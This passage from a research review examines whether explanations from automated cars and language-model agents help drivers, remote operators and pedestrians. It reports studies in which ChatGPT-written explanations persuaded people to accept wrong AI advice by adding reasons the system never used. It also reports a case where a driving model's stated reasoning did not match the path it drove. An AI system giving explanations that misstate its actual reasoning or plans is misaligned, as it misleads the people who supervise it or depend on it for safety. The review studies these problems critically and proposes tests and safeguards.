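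The explanations did not raise trust and had no effect on acceptance, but people who received them felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. Their trust fell after one takeover, caused by roadworks, while the trust of people without explanations stayed the same throughout.

A driver who learns that the car can't handle roadworks has a reason to trust it less near them. If the fall in trust was limited to those situations, it would be better calibration, even though a company might regard it as a failure. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened. Researchers could test it by taking the same people past several more construction zones and checking whether those who had heard the explanation looked up sooner there while staying just as relaxed on an open road.

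The car should also wait until well after the driver takes the wheel to give an explanation. If drivers need about 40 seconds to regain stable control, an explanation that starts as soon as they touch the wheel interrupts the most difficult part. The car could wait until the driver hands control back, and then say that it can't follow temporary lane markings. The explanation would come too late for that takeover, but it could help with the next one.

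### If a language model writes the request

Researchers scripted the messages in the Saarland and Virginia Tech experiments, and the description of the August 2026 dataset leaves out who or what wrote its explanations. These results therefore don't show how people drive after hearing a takeover request written by a language model.

They do suggest that such a model would be most likely to cause harm by delaying the warning. In the comparison described earlier, a driving model took 6.58 seconds to write out its reasoning. If a car waited that long before speaking, the driver would have less than half a second left of a seven-second allowance. The alarm and the instruction to take over should therefore be fixed and immediate, and a short reason such as "Right lane closed" can come from a template.

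Accuracy is a bigger problem. Taylor and colleagues' drivers took almost a second longer when a third of the robot's information was wrong. A model that gets the reason directly from the driving system, such as a sensor fault or a limit on a map, has little chance to make such errors. A commentator outside the driving system would have to guess, much as the assessor did, and a driver who believed a wrong guess might watch a motorcyclist while the real problem was somewhere else.

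A language model can do more when there is time. In the minute before a planned takeover, it could briefly tell the driver about a tunnel or a lane closure, and update the message if the traffic changed. Afterwards, it could answer the question the assessors kept asking themselves. To find out whether either helps, researchers would need to compare the model's messages with scripted ones while keeping the alarm the same, and measure both how soon people touch the wheel and how they drive past the barrier.

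## Do explanations help people stay alert and catch the car's mistakes?

A car can issue a takeover request only if it detects that it needs help. If the driving system misses a pedestrian, it won't issue a request, so someone has to notice the mistake and act unprompted. At level 2, the driver has to watch for such mistakes for the whole journey. A level 3 driver may look away from the road but must stay awake and fit to drive. Staff in a remote centre may have to judge whether a stopped car had a good reason to stop.

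A level 2 driver has very little time to step in when the car fails to detect a pedestrian. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards someone on a crossing has to start braking about 32 metres away to stop comfortably (slowing by 3 metres per second every second). A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard (8 metres per second every second) needs about 26 metres to stop. The car covers the 6 metres between those points in less than half a second, so a driver who waits to see whether it will brake will probably brake too late.

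An explanation could give the driver more time to respond to the car's mistake if the driver is watching the road. If a voice says "Road clear, keeping to 50" when the car is still 60 metres from a pedestrian, a driver who can see the pedestrian learns that the car has misread the scene, with almost two and a half seconds left to react. But the same message gives a driver who is looking at a phone a reason to keep looking at it.

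Text on a display is a further problem because the driver has to look away from the road to read it. *ChatGPT on the Road* cites an analysis of 100 vehicles in everyday use, in which looking away from the road for 1.7 seconds or longer significantly increased the risk of an accident. At four words a second, a driver could read about seven words in 1.7 seconds.

### Keeping a level 3 driver awake

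Drivers with nothing to do become drowsy and inattentive, which researchers call passive fatigue. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation with a language model would reduce this fatigue. Forty people each spent about 55 minutes in a level 3 prototype car on a closed track in Queensland, Australia, with a safety driver beside them.

For the first half hour, participants watched videos and responded to three takeover requests. The safety driver then switched off the videos, and the car drove seven identical three-minute laps. At the start of the sixth lap, Zoe, an agent that used GPT-4, talked with 25 of the participants for two minutes. It asked them, for example, "What can you see around us?" and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 rode in silence.

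Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 (sleepiest) before the drive and at the start of the fifth and seventh laps. Before the conversation with Zoe, ratings didn't differ reliably between the group that talked to her and the group that didn't. Afterwards, the people who had talked to Zoe felt less sleepy than before and less sleepy than the other group. On video, they also looked around more and fidgeted less, though some kept yawning.

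This is reasonable evidence that a short conversation makes people feel more awake for a short time. The final rating came only about a minute after the conversation ended, and Cockram and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts. Participants also weren't very sleepy just before the conversation, when the average rating across both groups was 4.29, on the alert side of the midpoint.

The language model may not have been necessary either. Cockram and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Mahajan and others, in which pre-recorded messages every three minutes also reduced sleepiness. The Queensland control group heard nothing, so we can't tell from this experiment whether GPT-4 worked better than a recording or a radio quiz would have.

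The agent Zoe asked people to describe the road instead of explaining the car's decisions, which may be a better way to keep them watching. A question like "What can you see ahead?" contains no claim about what the car has detected, so it can't falsely reassure a driver. However, some participants worried that Zoe would draw people's eyes away from the road, and several who were already alert because they distrusted the car found it distracting.

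The study also didn't measure whether people caught mistakes. One participant took control without being asked, to avoid wildlife beside the track, but that person was in the silent group. Every drive ended with a takeover, but the paper's analysis excludes these takeovers. Feng (2026) concludes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that it is still unresolved whether the changes seen on the track improve takeovers.

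Feng also explains why a conversation can make a driver look readier than they are. If a car asks its driver to look at some roadworks, and the driver glances up and says "I'm ready", they may have understood the scene or may just be complying. The increased scanning in Queensland is similarly ambiguous because Zoe had asked people to look around.

### Talking while driving manually

*ChatGPT on the Road*, described earlier, compared a GPT-4 agent, a scripted agent and no agent, and also measured how well people drove. Its 40 participants, whose average age was 24, drove a simulator themselves for about 15 minutes in each condition. Four unpleasant events, such as a dog or a child running into the road, interrupted each drive. Both agents responded to each event with the same scripted sympathy, but participants could also talk freely to the GPT-4 agent.

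People drove more steadily with the GPT-4 agent. Their forward acceleration varied 15% less than with no agent and 11% less than with the scripted one, and their lane position varied 16% less than with either. The researchers had thought conversation might distract drivers. They suggest it didn't because drivers could wait for an easy stretch of road to talk.

These results measure how smoothly people drove, not how soon they noticed the dog or the child. People drove without an automated system, so the agent had no system decisions to explain and the drivers had no system mistakes to catch. A person who is steering also has a constant reason to watch the road, which a level 2 driver lacks, so conversation could help the person steering but distract the level 2 driver.

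Participants did ask for help with the drive. Of the 251 remarks and questions the researchers sorted by topic, 63 were about things like why another driver was honking or whether it was all right to overtake. The agent ran in the ChatGPT app on a tablet behind the seat, so it probably had no view of the road.

The GPT-4 agent earned more emotional trust than the scripted one (3.77 against 2.63). The difference in cognitive trust, which rests on judgments of ability, was small and could be due to chance (4.82 against 4.64). Liking the agent doesn't teach a supervising driver when to step in.

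### When an explanation argues for the wrong answer

Better evidence on catching errors comes from studies in which people judge an AI system's advice at a desk. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants read a table of grades, finances and family background and made a prediction. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and made a final choice. The system was right about 11 of the 15.

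One group saw only the suggestion. Three other groups also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text written by ChatGPT. The analysis included 283 people.

Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds that people would abandon their own answer for the system's by about 6.5, although the margin of error runs from 2 to 22. The bar chart multiplied them by about 4.9. The table shows how often people switched when they disagreed with the system:

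| Who, and what they saw | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Experience with AI, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Everyone, all formats | 48% | 34% | 14 points |

In 73.3% of the cases where someone without AI experience had the right answer and the system had the wrong one, the person switched to the wrong answer after reading the text. These people switched to the system's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Spillner and colleagues didn't test this comparison statistically, and it may rest on few cases.

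The text may have been persuasive because it offered reasons that the system never used. ChatGPT received a list of how much each fact had mattered and added possible explanations, such as that a stable economy might have helped a student find part-time work. A language model that receives only a car's actions and a list of nearby objects can add reasons in the same way.

People also paid little attention to explanations when the system agreed with them. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to show they had read it. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In all of these cases, the system had agreed with the person's first choice. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the system agreed with them.

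If drivers behave similarly, they will examine an explanation when the car surprises them, for example by braking on an empty road. They are less likely to examine one when the car carries on as expected, as it would if it had failed to detect a pedestrian the driver hadn't seen either.

Predicting whether a student will drop out is very different from supervising a moving car. Participants had no time limit, and they couldn't check the answer by looking out of a window. Their task was closer to that of remote staff, who decide from a screen whether to accept a car's explanation for stopping. If the car reports a blocked lane, a long, fluent explanation might persuade staff to leave the car where it is, even if the camera shows only a plastic bag.

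### Giving reasons against the answer

An explanation can also point out why the system might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested such counter-explanations on two tasks. In one, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions. In the other, doctors diagnosed invented patients from a list of symptoms.

Each person worked through 30 problems. They gave an answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. High trust made people less careful. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

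The researchers had GPT-4o write one or two reasons why each possible answer might be wrong. The assistant showed these reasons only to people whose last trust rating was above 8. At those moments, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10–23%, and the accuracy of people's final decisions rose by 8–20%. The benefit was smaller when the assistant showed the reasons every time. With an overconfident assistant, people whose trust was high did worse when they always saw the reasons than when they never saw them, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely.

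Some of the improvement may have come from slowing people down. In a separate test on the science questions, a compulsory ten-second pause when trust was high, with no reasons given, also led people to accept fewer wrong answers. A remote operator could have time for such a pause, but a car at 100 km/h travels almost 280 metres in ten seconds.

In a car, a counter-explanation might be "Keeping to 50, but the parked van could be hiding someone." This tells a supervising driver where to look, whereas "Road clear" suggests there is no need to. But if the car said this beside every parked van, it would soon have the same problem as the assistant that always gave counter-explanations.

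To choose the right moments, the car would need to know how much the driver trusts it. The participants reported their trust after every problem, which drivers won't do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour in the task, but the estimates weren't accurate enough to identify moments of high or low trust. The participants also learned after each answer whether the assistant had been right. Drivers often don't find out, because a mistake may have no visible effect, as when the car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement.

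### Explaining only what the driver has missed

A car could instead track the driver's eyes to decide when to explain its actions. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose that the car compare what it has detected with what the driver has noticed, and explain only what the driver has missed. When the car slows for a pedestrian, they consider an explanation redundant and potentially distracting if the driver has already looked at the pedestrian, but critical for safety if the driver hasn't seen them.

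Rakotonirainy and colleagues note that a driver may clearly see an object, such as a mattress on a motorway or a horse crossing a junction, without knowing what the car will do about it. Their proposal therefore also considers how unusual the object is, how experienced the driver is and how much the driver already has to think about.

This could work well for a level 3 driver who looks up from a film and needs to know what has changed. It is less suitable for catching the car's mistakes, because it covers only things the car has detected and the driver hasn't. A level 2 driver has to notice when the car has missed something the driver has seen, such as a pedestrian.

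The rule could even make that harder. Suppose the driver is looking at the pedestrian and the car says nothing. The silence could mean that the car has detected both the pedestrian and the driver's gaze, or that it has missed the pedestrian. Hearing "Pedestrian ahead" would show the driver that the car had detected the pedestrian too. A small mark on the windscreen around each detected person might do the same with less interruption, provided the driver noticed when a mark was missing.

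Rakotonirainy and colleagues are collecting the spoken reasoning of 37 experienced drivers, including instructors, to use as templates for explanations. They plan to test the templates with passengers on a continuous automated drive. This would show how passengers use explanations, but not whether explanations help a supervising driver catch more mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes people catch

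To measure whether people catch the car's mistakes, researchers have to plant faults in its driving and count how often people step in. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, Kaneko and Yamada (2024) used a simple version of this method but gave participants no explanations. Forty-nine people watched 22 scenes filmed from a car they believed was driving itself, and pressed the space bar whenever they felt they should intervene. The AI system performed well in the first seven scenes, poorly in the next nine and well again in the last six.

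The researchers recorded whether each person pressed a key to intervene during each ten-second window. They counted it as overtrust when someone did nothing while the system was performing worse than a human would. Strictly, this measures reliance rather than trust, because a person might fail to press the key through boredom or slow reactions. The clips were also recordings, so pressing the key couldn't prevent a crash and failing to press it had no consequences.

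An experiment on explanations could add a simulator with real controls and randomly assign people to silence, short scripted explanations or explanations from a language model. A version for remote staff would need different faults and measurements:

| | Level 2 driver | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | The car misses a pedestrian and keeps its speed | The car stops for a plastic bag and reports a blocked lane |
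| Fault caught | The driver brakes in time | The operator tells the car to continue |
| Needless intervention | The driver brakes although the car is about to | The operator overrides a justified stop |
| Timing | Distance left when the driver brakes | Seconds until the decision |
| Attention | When the driver first looks at the pedestrian | Whether the operator checks the cameras before deciding |

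An experiment should pair each planted fault with a similar situation that the car handles well. Otherwise, an explanation that made people intervene all the time would seem to help them catch mistakes. The experiment should also vary whether the explanation reveals the fault ("Road clear" when a pedestrian is ahead) or hides it ("Slowing for the pedestrian" when the car isn't slowing), since a language model could produce either.

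Feng recommends recording the situation, what the language-model agent did, and what the person and the vehicle did next, even when the agent stayed silent. If the agent chooses when to speak, it may speak mostly in easy situations, which would make its explanations seem more helpful than they are. Researchers can avoid this by assigning explanations at random.

Choosing how many faults to plant is difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of faults caught, researchers would need nearly 400 planted faults for each kind of explanation. With four faults per person, that is almost 100 people per group, and probably more, because the same person tends to respond similarly each time. Planting more faults per drive would require fewer people, but drivers who had already caught several would start watching for the next one, whereas a driver whose car has made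 no visible mistake for months has much less reason to watch.

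## Do explanations affect pedestrians and other drivers?

Someone about to cross in front of a driverless car can't control its brakes and has a few seconds to judge whether it will stop. They can rely only on its movement and any external signals.

In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications on how self-driving cars communicate with people around them. They report that pedestrians mainly go by whether a vehicle slows, stops or edges forward, and that this largely holds when they see no driver. Jayaraman and colleagues describe one experiment in which the driver wore a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty. Pedestrians could generally still tell whether it was going to stop. Without a visible driver, they lose eye contact and gestures, which help when the car's movement is ambiguous.

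### Crossing in front of a simulated car

Jayaraman and colleagues studied trust in cars that communicated only by moving. Thirty people, 28 of them students, wore virtual reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They had to carry three balls across a one-way street, which made them cross repeatedly without knowing that the researchers were studying how they crossed. Driverless cars approached at 56 km/h and drove in one of three styles. Participants experienced each style with and without a traffic light at the crossing.

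| Driving style | Distance at which the car reacts | What it does for someone waiting to cross | How aggressive it seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | Slows to 14 km/h | 2.67 |
| Normal | 30 m | Slows to 25 km/h | 3.44 |
| Aggressive | 10 m | Keeps its speed | 4.24 |

Every car stopped for a person in its lane, though nobody told the participants this. Participants trusted the cars less when they found them more aggressive (a correlation of −0.47) and trusted them more when the crossing had a traffic light (0.33). The light also weakened the link between aggressiveness and trust, perhaps because people expect a driverless car to obey a red light however aggressively it drives.

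The result for driving style is weaker than it sounds. The researchers mainly analyzed how aggressive each participant thought the car was, and someone who distrusted it for another reason might also have called it aggressive. The driving style the researchers assigned had a correlation of only −0.08 with trust, which could easily be chance.

The more pedestrians trusted the cars, the more risks they took. They stepped out when the cars were closer, and spent more time crossing without the right of way or away from the crossing. With the normal and aggressive cars, they also looked less at approaching traffic as they crossed. A signal that raises pedestrians' trust might therefore make them less careful, although this experiment didn't test such signals.

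### Lights and symbols

Waymo's cars have a display on the roof. When a car stops for people on a crossing, the display shows them that the car is yielding and shows drivers behind that a pedestrian is crossing, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel describe in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024). Telling drivers why the car has stopped could prevent a crash, because a driver who saw only a stationary car might try to overtake it and hit the person crossing. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest how each group may interpret the signals but don't report testing them on pedestrians or drivers.

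Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself, but not whether it will stop. In China, most of the driverless cars for which Tran and colleagues found documentation appear to have no special external signals.

Researchers still disagree about whether such signals are necessary. Experiments in virtual reality tend to favour them, while trials with physical prototypes or hidden drivers have given more mixed results. In *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), a virtual reality study of an external human-machine interface (eHMI), forty people took part as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver. A band of cyan light around the driverless car pulsed slowly when the car was going to give way. With the light, people in all three roles trusted the car more, felt safer and found the situation less mentally demanding.

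The scene for drivers was a junction where three cars each had to wait for another. Drivers could tell little from how the cars moved, so it makes sense that a light would help. But the researchers tested only situations in which the driverless car gave way. The light was always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

A car could also show pedestrians how certain it is. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo and Tran (2025) had 26 people cross a virtual road in front of a car that showed its confidence either as a percentage on a display or through its movement. The percentage conveyed uncertainty better and improved trust and perceived safety.

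### Signals designed by a language model

Designers fixed all of these signals in advance. A language model could produce signals for situations the designers hadn't planned for, such as when a taxi can't stop where its passenger is standing and the passenger has to walk further along the road.

That request was one of eight messages in *Automating eHMI Action Design with LLMs for Automated Vehicle Communication* (Xia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote the messages and described each scene, and language models generated actions to convey the messages. The models could use robotic eyes, a robotic arm on the roof, a bar of 15 lights or a screen showing faces. For the light bar, a model listed which lights should be on at each step and how fast they should change.

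Four language models and two human designers produced 320 animations. Forty people watched videos of them and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each animation expressed its intended message. The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 2.73 and the human designers 2.77, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that language models can come close to human designers, but both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so neither did well. The raters also knew the intended message, whereas a pedestrian who sees the lights change has to guess what they mean.

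A follow-up, *See2Refine* (Xia, Gui and colleagues, 2026), used automatic feedback to train a small language model to design signals. Software turned each signal into a video, and a second model that can interpret images rated it. Over three rounds, the first model became more likely to design the kinds of signal that scored well. People then rated the signals, at first without knowing the message.

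Eighteen people then judged the results, nine for the eyes and nine for the light bar. On average, they rated the model's signals about 8% higher than those it produced before training, but it still ranked fourth out of five, behind GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. The automatic ratings of trust hardly changed during training. The researchers suspect that it is harder for a model to judge trust from a video than to judge whether a signal fits its message.

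Neither study had participants cross a real or simulated road, and neither compared the signals with a car that had none. The studies show which signals people prefer on a screen, but not whether a generated signal changes how much pedestrians trust a car or when they step out. In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), participants repeatedly crossed a road in virtual reality, and an optimisation method adjusted the cars' signals over the course of the study. Researchers could use the same setup to better test a language model's signals.

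The models would also have to be faster and more reliable. The trained model took about seven seconds to design a signal on the researchers' computers, but a car braking comfortably from 36 km/h stops in just over three seconds. After the last round of training, about 11% of the model's light-bar designs were in a format that the display couldn't use. Car makers could avoid both problems by having a model design signals in advance, checking them, and letting the car choose from an approved set, but they would lose some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

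### Words, languages and replies

At four words a second, a pedestrian needs a little over a second to read the written message "I am stopping for you", and a car at 36 km/h travels about 12 metres in that time. The pedestrian must also be close enough to read it and know the language. Colley and colleagues chose a light partly because it works for children and people who don't speak the local language. But blind pedestrians can't see a light, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech. A language model could produce spoken messages in several languages, but it would have to identify the pedestrian's language or repeat the message in each one.

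Pedestrians might also want to answer the car. Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs*, built a prototype in which a person wearing an augmented reality headset can speak or gesture to a car. The car decides whether to comply, and the headset shows its answer. A program simpler than a conversational language model matches what the person says to one of five requests, and does nothing if its confidence in the match is below 80%.

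The researchers also surveyed 124 people, mostly young men in Portugal. About two thirds ranked "Car, stop" as the best of five spoken commands, while "Car, go around that" received the lowest ratings. If people mainly want to tell a car to stop, open-ended conversation would add little. It would also be harder for the car to handle beside a busy road, with traffic noise and several people who may be talking at once.

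### True for one pedestrian and false for another

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 36 km/h towards a crossing 25 metres ahead, where a pedestrian is waiting. The car displays "I am stopping for you". It needs about 17 metres to stop comfortably, so it hasn't started to brake. A second pedestrian, at the kerb 10 metres ahead of the car, reads the same words and steps out. Unless the car brakes hard, it will reach them about a second later at 34 km/h.

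The message matches the car's plan, because the car is going to stop for the first pedestrian. Training a model to make its messages match what the car will do would therefore not prevent this accident. Clérigo and colleagues point out that pedestrians have to work out whether a signal is meant for them or someone nearby, but few researchers have studied how to make the intended recipient clear. Tran and colleagues counted 43 studies involving several pedestrians or vehicles, and only 13 on whether a signal can address a particular person.

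The automatic training that Xia and colleagues used in 2026 could make the problem worse. The videos showed each signal only from the position of the person it was meant for, and a signal scored higher if it seemed to be addressed to that person. A signal that seemed to be addressed to everyone on the street would therefore score just as well as one that seemed to be addressed only to the intended person. The researchers could fix this by adding a second view from where a bystander would stand, and lowering the score if the signal seemed to be addressed to the bystander too.

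Waymo's display shows different messages to people in front of the car and people behind it, but two pedestrians on the same pavement can see the same side, so one may read a message meant for the other. A headset could show a message to only one person, if pedestrians were willing to wear one. It is easier to choose words that are true for everyone who reads them, such as "Stopping at the crossing". A pedestrian standing before the crossing can tell from this that the car will pass them before it stops. An arrow showing where the car is heading has the same advantage. In the Portuguese survey, such an arrow was one of the two clearest of six headset displays, and 41% of people ranked it first.

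Another of the six displays said "Safe to cross", although one car stopping does not make the whole road safe. In the virtual street that Colley and colleagues built, the driverless car stopped for the pedestrian, but human drivers in the far lane did not. A pedestrian who took the message literally could walk past the stopped car and into the path of another.

A message can also be false for everyone, if the car announces that it will stop and then doesn't. In earlier tests, a driving model's stated reasoning similarly didn't match the path it followed. A supervising driver could still brake, but a pedestrian who has already stepped out may have no time to get back. Clérigo and colleagues cite research by Holländer and others showing that a reassuring display can create overtrust if people don't check it against the car's movement.

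As a safeguard, the car could show "Stopping at the crossing" only once it is measurably slowing down, regardless of what a language model has written. In the example, the message would appear when the car was less than two metres from the second pedestrian, too late for them to step into the road because of it. But the first pedestrian would learn little from the message that they couldn't already see from the car's movement, which is one reason to doubt that cars need such displays.
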